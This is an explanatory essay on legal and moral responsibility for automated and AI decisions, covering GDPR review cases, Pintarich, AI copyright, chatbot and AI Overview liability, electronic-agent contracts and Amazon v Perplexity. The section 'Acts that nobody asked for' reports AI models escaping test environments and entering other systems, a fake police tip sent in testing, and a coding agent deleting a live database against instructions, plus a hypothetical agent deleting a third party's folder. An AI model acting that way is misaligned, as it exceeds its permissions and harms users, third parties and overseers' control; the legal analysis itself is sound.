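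The explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, but it would be just as useful to an employee who is supposed to review that decision. A phone-shop manager who knows only that CK has a low score can't tell whether it reflects unpaid bills or a mistaken address, so the manager can overrule it only by guessing.

In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (roughly, "Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) criticises a ruling that the GDPR's right to this information covers only fully automated decisions. Under that ruling, an organisation that adds a genuine reviewer may owe the person less information about the software than one that adds nobody, even if the software's advice was crucial. Metikoš prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. The EU AI Act, which legislators finished after Metikoš wrote the commentary, includes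 a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, so it may fill part of this gap.

### Uber's risk team in Krakow

The ruling that Metikoš criticises came from a group of cases in which drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One of those cases is the best-known European case on whether a human reviewer did enough.

Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to look at facts other than the software's warning. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that the two employees had to agree. This process was fairly demanding on paper, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that the decisions were not solely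 automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber said that staff in Krakow had investigated each case manually, but it did not explain how they had influenced the outcome. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or asked for their side. The court held that Uber had infringed Article 22 in those three cases.

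The fourth driver lost. Uber said someone had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court therefore found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023) describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on humans in the loop, which is accurate but could mislead. The court found that Uber had failed to prove that its employees in Krakow read what they approved. It did not find that they had approved everything without reading it. A company that kept proper records of what its reviewers examined and when they disagreed with the software might have won with the same process.

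Article 22 does not require an interview for a human to count as having decided. A reviewer might reach a careful conclusion by studying a driver's trips for an hour without speaking to him, and an interview might take place after the result was already fixed. But an interview gives the reviewer information that the software did not have, and it leaves a witness who can describe what happened. It is therefore probably better evidence that a human decided than an internal protocol, which shows only what employees were supposed to do.

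Uber was also slow to give the drivers the information they had requested about how it made its decisions. In October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) reported. The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €825 million over suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*, the authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations. This dispute is more basic than the one about Krakow because it concerns whether any human took part at all.

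### What regulators expect of a reviewer

European data protection authorities published guidelines on Article 22 in 2017, before these cases, and revised them in 2018. Metikoš explains that under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, a requirement that BDK Advokati repeats in its comment on the Uber ruling.

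In Uber's case, authority would mean that an employee in Krakow could keep a driver's account open without persuading a manager. Competence would mean understanding what fraud looks like in the trip records and what innocent behaviour can resemble it. For example, a driver who cancels many trips might be manipulating the system or might have a faulty phone. To consider all the relevant data, the employee would need to look at the trips and anything the driver had said, not just the software's warning.

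These requirements are useful because an outsider can check most of them. A court can read a job description, ask what training the reviewer had and find out which information appeared on the screen. It is much harder to check how the reviewer used that authority, training and information. An employee with full authority, good training and a complete file can still approve 200 cases in a seven-hour shift, or one about every two minutes. That may be long enough to confirm that a payment was late, but not to investigate an allegation of fraud. The guidelines don't set a minimum time, and it is hard to see how they could, although experiments suggest that reviewers commonly defer to the software.

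The timing of the review also matters. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions from a body that works with London's councils, notes that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and an organisation may have to provide it to comply with the law. LOTI expects the review to be timely, competent and meaningful. If a council lets software refuse a housing application and an official looks at it only if the applicant complains, the council has made an automated decision with a safeguard. Even an excellent review by the official doesn't change who made the original refusal.

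### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

This defines "solely" but leaves "meaningful" undefined. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for secondary legislation that may define it. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, began consulting on new guidance. For now, the tests of authority, competence and relevant data are still a sensible starting point.

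The reference to profiling looks like a modest version of *SCHUFA*. If a bank employee refuses a loan mainly because of a credit score, a British court would have to count that against the bank's claim that the employee was meaningfully involved. But the court would be considering the bank's decision. The new wording does not clearly make the credit agency's score a decision in its own right, and British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit.

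The Act also makes it less important whether the human review was real. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replace a general prohibition and its narrow exceptions with a more permissive approach based on safeguards. The restrictions remain much tighter for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that in all other cases people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. For most British companies, whether a reviewer is merely symbolic therefore no longer determines whether a decision is lawful. It can still determine whether the person affected is entitled to the safeguards, including the chance to have a human look at the decision again.

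The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a reform package called the Digital Omnibus. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. The package was still a proposal when Nannini and colleagues published their study in April 2026, and it can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The Commission's version keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to distinguish real reviewers from symbolic ones.

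### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Article 22 presupposes that a machine can make a decision without any person thinking about it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a power to cancel interest on unpaid tax, two of the three judges took almost the opposite view.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all of the interest, and an officer in Hobart named Celantano discussed the request with both men by phone. Pintarich offered to pay the tax in full. According to Celantano's notes, the office would go on considering the interest, but the trial judge accepted that Pintarich might have understood that one payment would end the matter.

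Celantano then typed information into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The resulting letter carried the name of a Deputy Commissioner and read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". It described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and later could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* quotes a later account that the system did not let the officer alter the text or the interest calculation.

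Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could get a loan. He showed the letter to his bank, which lent him the money, and he paid on time. The figure in the letter was about $318,000 less than his account showed. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed interest. In May 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that this last decision was invalid because the office could use its power to cancel the interest only once and had already used it in the letter. The case therefore depended on whether the letter contained or recorded a decision.

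All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would clear both the tax and the interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest under this section requires an official to reach a conclusion through "a mental process", followed by an "objective manifestation" of that conclusion, such as a letter. The letter satisfied only the second requirement. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but he had not reached any conclusion about cancelling the interest. He didn't think he had the authority to cancel so much, although in fact he did. No one else at the office had considered the request either, so there was no decision.

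Celantano was involved at every stage. He took the calls, chose the template, entered the figures and caused the letter to go out. But he never reached a conclusion about the interest, which was the decisive element.

Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, a court should ask whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had been doing his job, with the authority to do it, when he dealt with the request. Kerr compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. The official can't disown such a letter by explaining that he meant something else.

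Kerr also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated. Government departments were already using software to make decisions in bulk, and under at least one Australian statute a computer's decision counted as the agency's. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when technology has changed how agencies make decisions.

### Who pays when nobody was thinking

The majority's approach puts the risk of a letter the agency sent unread on the person who receives it. Pintarich had done what the letter asked and still owed interest. His bank may have been misled too, because it lent him money after seeing a letter that appeared to state his whole liability. Under Kerr's approach, the agency would bear the risk, at least until it had the letter corrected or set aside by some recognised procedure.

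The majority's view has some merit, because Parliament had allowed the office to cancel this kind of interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, such as that special circumstances made it fair. If a letter nobody had considered could cancel the interest, a typing error could give away public money without anyone applying those conditions. Kerr's approach offers some protection against this, since a court can hold an apparent decision invalid if the official made a serious legal mistake, but the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue that.

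But Kerr seems to have the better answer on risk. Celantano could have prevented the problem by reading a short letter, whereas Pintarich had no way to find out what Celantano was thinking. The majority's test also gives agencies a questionable advantage. An agency can enforce an unread letter that favours it, and the recipient may never learn that nobody considered it. If the letter proves expensive, the agency can call the official to testify that he wasn't thinking about that part. The majority expected that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter, but the agency will hold most of that evidence.

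The test could also occasionally help citizens. Someone who received a demand for money that the signer had not read could argue that nobody had decided to make it. This would be hard to prove, and a person who wants a demand reviewed may be worse off if the court finds that there was no decision to review.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, and developments since 2018 support him. A template system can insert the wrong sentence from a fixed stock, but an AI system that drafts each letter afresh can make a promise that nobody at the agency has considered, in fluent language that gives the recipient no reason for suspicion.

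*Pintarich* doesn't settle how courts would treat every letter of that kind. If an official reads an AI draft, agrees with it and signs, both of the majority's requirements seem to be met, even if the software wrote every word. If she signs without reading it, she has performed an outward act but apparently reached no conclusion. The case is harder if she has decided, as a general policy, to accept whatever the software recommends. She has then reached a conclusion about the software but not about the taxpayer. The judgment suggests that this would not be enough, because it treated each request as needing its own conclusion.

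The case is also a narrower precedent than it first appears. Both sides had agreed that the power to cancel interest required a decision, and the majority accepted that its general description of a decision might not suit every context. On appeal, Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not fairly go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at the trial, so someone in his position might still succeed with one of them. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

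Article 22 leads to nearly the opposite result when human thought is similarly absent. Uber could not show that a human had considered the drivers' cases, but it had still made decisions, and the drivers gained rights because of how it had made them. Pintarich, by contrast, lost the benefit of the letter because nobody at the tax office had considered his interest charges. The EU rule protects people from decisions made without human thought, so it would be useless if these did not count as decisions. The Australian section gives an official a discretion, and the majority thought that using a discretion involves thinking about it.

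### Why signing a picture does not make someone its author

An official can make a decision her own by reading a draft and adopting it. But approving a picture that a machine generated is not enough for copyright protection under American law, which covers only original expression created by a human.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in an image and named his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the D.C. Circuit held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the court refused to consider this because he had raised it too late. The ruling therefore doesn't determine how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

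Jason Allen made a picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney. He said that he entered at least 624 prompts and then edited the result with other software. The US Copyright Office was willing to consider his own edits, but it refused to register the picture in 2023 because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. He challenges that refusal in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which he filed in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

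The Copyright Office took the general position in a January 2025 report that a prompt mostly conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that the system determines how to express them. The same prompt can produce quite different pictures, which suggests that the user doesn't control the expression. Entering hundreds of prompts gives the user more results to choose from, but in the Office's view it still doesn't give them control over the expression. The Office accepted that its answer might be different for future tools that give users more control.

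Allen's supporters can reply that photographers rely on machines too. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting, and these choices were visible in the picture. Someone who types "a man in a velvet jacket" has made fewer such choices. A user who describes every fold of the jacket has a stronger claim, and it is not obvious why no amount of description could be enough.

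People can still hold copyright in what they add. Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office protected her text and her selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the individual images.

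## Whose statement or transaction it is: AI agents acting for a business or a user

Thaler and Allen both wanted to own the copyright in their software's output, but companies are usually less willing to claim output that turns out to be a false statement. American copyright law requires a human author, but courts in Germany and a tribunal in Canada have readily found that a company made a statement that none of its employees wrote or read.

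### A scam that no source described

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes in answer to a search, appeared above the usual links. It began with "Yes" and included accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection, along with advice for readers on what to do.

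In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich I Regional Court granted most of the injunction that the publisher and its subsidiary had requested. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies named in the overview. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

Google's main defence was that it only displays other people's information. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm, liable only once someone has notified it of a manifest violation. The Munich court held that an overview is different because it answers the question in its own words, under its own headings, and in this case with claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its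 algorithms, so the statements were Google's own.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew, in DW's translation, that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly." The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts had already said this about newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The overview was complete on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. Google can't easily dispute this, because the feature is meant to save people that work.

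The judges worried about a gap similar to the one in *SCHUFA*. The publisher could not sue the linked websites over the accusations, because those websites had never made them. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy for a false claim that took some effort to disprove.

The person searching also had some control over the result, since they had chosen to ask about scams, but this did not make the accusation theirs. The court distinguished the question raised by a search term from the answer given in the overview.

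The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but does not award damages, and such an order does not require fault. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

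The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he multiplies an error rate of about 10% by more than five trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This assumes every search produces an overview, so the true figure must be lower, and most errors defame nobody. But even a tiny fraction of 16,000 a second would be too many for employees to review one at a time.

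Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that named its fragrances alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges did not consider the overviews statements by Google and found that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers. The article questions the second point because Google chooses the model and decides how to present the answers. This criticism seems right.

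The two rulings may still be compatible. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out that the Berlin overviews largely repeated what the search results already showed, while the Munich ones added accusations. The legal questions also differed. The perfume company had to show that Google had used its trademarks in Google's own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. An overview could therefore count as Google's own statement in defamation law without being its own commercial communication in trademark law.

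### What the chatbot told the customer

A business has an even weaker case for disowning a chatbot's statements when the chatbot is on its own website. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of a German cosmetic clinic whether its directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were, and in reply to two further questions it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Both men are doctors, but neither had qualified as a specialist.

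The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic for misleading advertising. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers, and that its training material had contained nothing false about the directors. This defence resembled the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers given by a clinic's chatbot were the clinic's own conduct, although it accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers. The clinic had decided to run the chatbot and could determine how it communicated. The court inferred this control partly from how easily the clinic stopped the false answers after the complaint, using a new instruction and a word filter. That inference is a little hasty, because blocking a known error is much easier than predicting an unknown one. However,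 the judges also thought a patient considering cosmetic treatment was bound to ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have tested that question first.

The court did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

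DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm decision with a better-known Canadian one. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could book immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page correctly stating that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within the 90 days, and was refused.

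In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase that many accounts, including Schneier's, mistakenly attribute to the airline. The airline's actual argument was arguably worse, since companies are routinely liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

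The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. It therefore rejected the defence that Google later tried in Munich, even though the correct answer in the tribunal's case was only one click away.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent because it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and Air Canada provided almost no evidence. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that the statement was Air Canada's, that it was wrong and, unlike in the German cases, that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal found that it had failed, but explained this mainly by rejecting the airline's excuses. A company that could show thorough testing might avoid liability, even though the chatbot's words would still be the company's.

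If an employee had approved each answer before the chatbot sent it, the statement would still have been the airline's. The employee's review would have been relevant to whether the airline took reasonable care, and it might well have helped Moffatt, because an employee who had the fare rules to hand and still approved the wrong answer would look careless.

### Contracts that nobody read

A statement can mislead someone even if nobody intended it to. Contracts seem harder because lawyers traditionally describe them as agreements between people. American legislatures dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when the main worry was software that reordered stock.

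Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (West Virginia Legislature, *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*). Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If a carmaker's computer orders more bolts whenever stock falls below a set level, the carmaker has agreed to buy them. This is almost the reverse of *Pintarich*, in which an official's letter had no effect because he had not thought about its main point. The Australian majority was interpreting a power Parliament had given to an official, whereas a carmaker needs nobody's permission to delegate its purchasing.

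The Act protects people who make mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 10 while buying from an automated shop can cancel if the shop's system gave them no chance to correct the error. They must tell the seller promptly, return or destroy what they received as the seller reasonably directs, and not have benefited from it. Shops can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen. A buyer who clicks through the screen without reading it can still lose the right to cancel, because the rule depends on whether they had an opportunity to notice the mistake.

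This protection covers only errors that a human makes. If the buyer's own AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, the commentary treats that as a system error and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, which usually gives the buyer less protection. A buyer who orders through an agent may therefore lose a right they would have had if they had mistyped the number themselves.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. For example, a stationer that receives an order for 1,000 printers from a two-person office would have trouble enforcing it. The model law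 has legal force only in countries that enact it, and most have not.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Under agency law, one person's acts count as another's only within limits. Suppose a firm sends its assistant to buy an office chair and he buys a sailing boat in the firm's name. The firm does not have to pay unless it gave the seller reason to think the assistant had authority. The seller can usually sue the assistant instead, for claiming authority he did not have.

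This arrangement does not fit software, which cannot agree to anything or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The commentary on the Act that contains section 14 likewise describes an electronic agent as a tool.

The difference between a tool and a human assistant matters most when the software exceeds its instructions. Suppose a user gives an AI agent a budget of $200 and it spends $2,000. On a strict reading of the law, she couldn't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has none, and the seller couldn't sue the agent as it might sue a human assistant. She would therefore be bound more tightly by her software's actions than by a human assistant's.

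Courts may not be that strict. The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition to fit such programs. A seller who knew about the $200 limit would also be in a weak position under ordinary contract law, however the software was classified.

Credit card rules raise a similar problem. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but it defines these as charges made by a person who lacked authority. An AI agent that overspends is not a person, and the cardholder gave it the card. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for purchases the customer did not want. Visa could promise this without waiting for courts to decide how the definition applies.

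### Ether at 250 times the price

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew, and they are hard to apply when the party was asleep while its software traded. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies by algorithm on Quoine's platform. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the platform off from outside market prices. Quoine's software then closed out some customers' positions by buying ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

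Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, at any time between writing the program and making the contract. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written the price of 10 bitcoin into the program as a fallback for when it had too little market data. He had not expected anyone to accept that price by mistake, and he knew nothing of the trades until they were over. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them.

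Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing these trades. Such a trader would obviously have thought they were a mistake, since no sane person would pay 250 times the going rate. Lord Mance's approach prevents a windfall, but it treats B2C2 as knowing something that nobody there knew when the trades took place.

B2C2 would probably have lost if an employee had watched the orders arrive and let them through, because B2C2 would then have known about the mistake, and the outcome depended on whether it knew. In the publisher's case in Munich, by contrast, an employee's knowledge would have made no difference to whether the overview was Google's statement.

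The majority's test works only if a programmer chose the behaviour. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always did the same thing with the same inputs, and one man had chosen the number 10. Nobody at a language model's developer chooses what price an agent will accept for a second-hand sofa. The user might have set a minimum, or might have typed only "sell this for me". A court could look to the user's knowledge, or follow Lord Mance and ask what a reasonable person would have realised. His approach seems easier to apply to such agents, because it does not require the court to identify who chose the behaviour, and perhaps nobody did.

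### Amazon and the borrowed key

A purchase that a shopping agent makes in a user's account raises few difficulties in contract law. The user pays, and the shop sends the goods. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an earlier step, the agent accessing the shop's website.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and in November 2025 sued it in federal court in California under federal and state computer-access laws. Amazon complained that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting on a user's instructions should have the same permissions as the user, and that Amazon therefore had no more right to exclude it than a customer's browser.

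Perplexity treats the assistant as belonging entirely to the user, while Amazon treats it as a service that Perplexity runs. Both descriptions are partly true. The user chooses the product, but Perplexity designed how Comet visits websites and decided whether it would identify itself.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month.

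The judge's distinction comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company used members' logins, with their consent, to collect information from Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held that the members' consent was not enough after Facebook had told the company to stay out. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

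If that reasoning applies to Comet, the user's control over the purchase does not answer Amazon's claim, however detailed the instructions were. The claim depends on whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity's access. A customer could therefore be bound to pay for a kettle as if they had ordered it themselves, while Perplexity was liable for the unauthorised access used to place the order. The weak point in the comparison is that a bank can see who is carrying the shotgun. If all the software ran on the customer's own computer, and the developer had no continuing part in what it did, it would be harder to show that the developer had accessed Amazon's systems.

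### Acts that nobody asked for

Perplexity at least intended Comet to visit Amazon. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems. According to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, no one had told them to. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Agents can also damage their own users' systems. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

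Stan writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable for such break-ins, which is truer of criminal law than of compensation. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. If no person intended the intrusion, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Krook reached a similar conclusion about the user whose software organised a pyramid scheme.

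A victim can sue for money without proving a crime. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company running the test had also built the model, so there was an obvious defendant. When a customer deploys an agent that another company developed, it is harder to decide which of them to sue.

Suppose the owner of a small design studio asks an AI agent to free up space in her online storage. The agent proposes to delete duplicate files from the studio's own folders, and she reads and approves the plan. The agent deletes the duplicates, finds that it needs more space, and deletes a folder that a museum had shared with the studio. The folder held the only copies of some photographs, which will cost $20,000 to take again.

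Schneier would hold the studio responsible. He argues that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them as such. A company is liable for its human writers' mistakes, and he thinks excusing the same mistakes when software makes them would be a "massive handout". On this view, the owner's approval makes no difference. Because she deployed the agent, the deletion is the studio's act whether or not it was in the plan.

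This works better for statements and contracts than for accidents. Once a court has decided that an order for bolts is the carmaker's, there is little left to dispute. But treating the deletion as the studio's own act does not show that the studio was careless, which negligence requires. Vicarious liability would have made the studio pay for damage caused by a careless human assistant, but it does not currently cover software. Schneier's comparison with employees is therefore a good argument for changing the law along the lines that Lim and Morgan propose, but a less accurate description of current law.

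If the law adopted the comparison, it would have to decide whether to keep the limits on an employer's liability. A human assistant who deleted the wrong folder while tidying would be doing his job badly, and the studio would be liable. If he broke into the business next door to use its storage, an American court might well find that he had acted outside the scope of his employment. It is hard to say when software has done that, because it has no private purposes.

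Under current negligence law, the museum has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The owner has a reasonable defence because she read the plan before approving it, and it did not mention the museum's folder. Her defence would be weaker if the plan had mentioned "shared folders" and she had approved it without reading it, as users of these agents often do. The museum could also ask why she gave the agent power to delete a client's files, and her care in reading the plan would not answer that.

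The developer may have been careless too. Software can often block any deletion the user has not approved, so a developer need not rely on the agent to follow the plan. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a developer could hardly claim that the risk of an agent exceeding its instructions was unforeseeable. But the museum would need evidence about how the agent worked, and the developer would hold most of it. If the studio and the developer were both reasonably careful, the museum would bear the loss.

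Strict liability avoids this by making someone pay without proof of carelessness. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The developer would have to pay for the photographs, and the owner's approval would not affect the museum's claim. Developers would therefore have a reason to prevent even accidents for which no court could find them at fault. The main objection is that a developer cannot see what each customer has connected to the agent, so it might have to pay for the loss when a studio kept a client's only copies in a folder that software could delete.

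European law will not help the museum much either. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to new products. It expressly includes software and can cover the loss of data, but only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was arguing for existing liability law over new rules. But existing law generally makes creators liable only if they were careless or their product was defective, which is much narrower than the liability he described.

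Other American proposals also focus on developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That would cover some of the break-ins, but not the museum's photographs, because the studio's agent hacked nothing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It seems to fit the museum's case better, because the museum is a third party.

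Under such a rule, the owner's approval could matter in a new way, because the plan she approved is the best evidence of what she intended. The museum's folder was not in that plan. The narrower and clearer the plan, the easier it would be to show that the deletion was unintended and that the developer should pay. If she had approved a plan to "delete anything we don't need", the developer could argue that the agent had done what she asked.

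None of these rules necessarily determines who pays in the end. If the museum recovers its $20,000 from the studio, the studio will try to recover that money from the developer, and their contract will probably affect how much it gets. Software companies often limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous year. Under that limit, if the studio's subscription was $40 a month, it would get back at most $480.

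## Moral responsibility when control is shared

Many people would find it unsatisfying that the museum might have to bear the loss of its photographs, and not only because of the $20,000. Other people's choices led to the loss, yet a court might find that none of those people did anything wrong. Philosophers ask whether anyone in such a case is morally responsible, meaning roughly that it would be fair to blame them or demand an explanation from them. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is, and they call this a responsibility gap.

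### How the gap is supposed to arise

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary objects. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes nobody is to blame. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we would not hold the technician responsible.

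Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had recorded after landing. Matthias also imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have predicted that wait.

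Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over what produced it and could foresee it well enough.
2. Nobody who makes or operates a learning machine has enough control and foresight over everything it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

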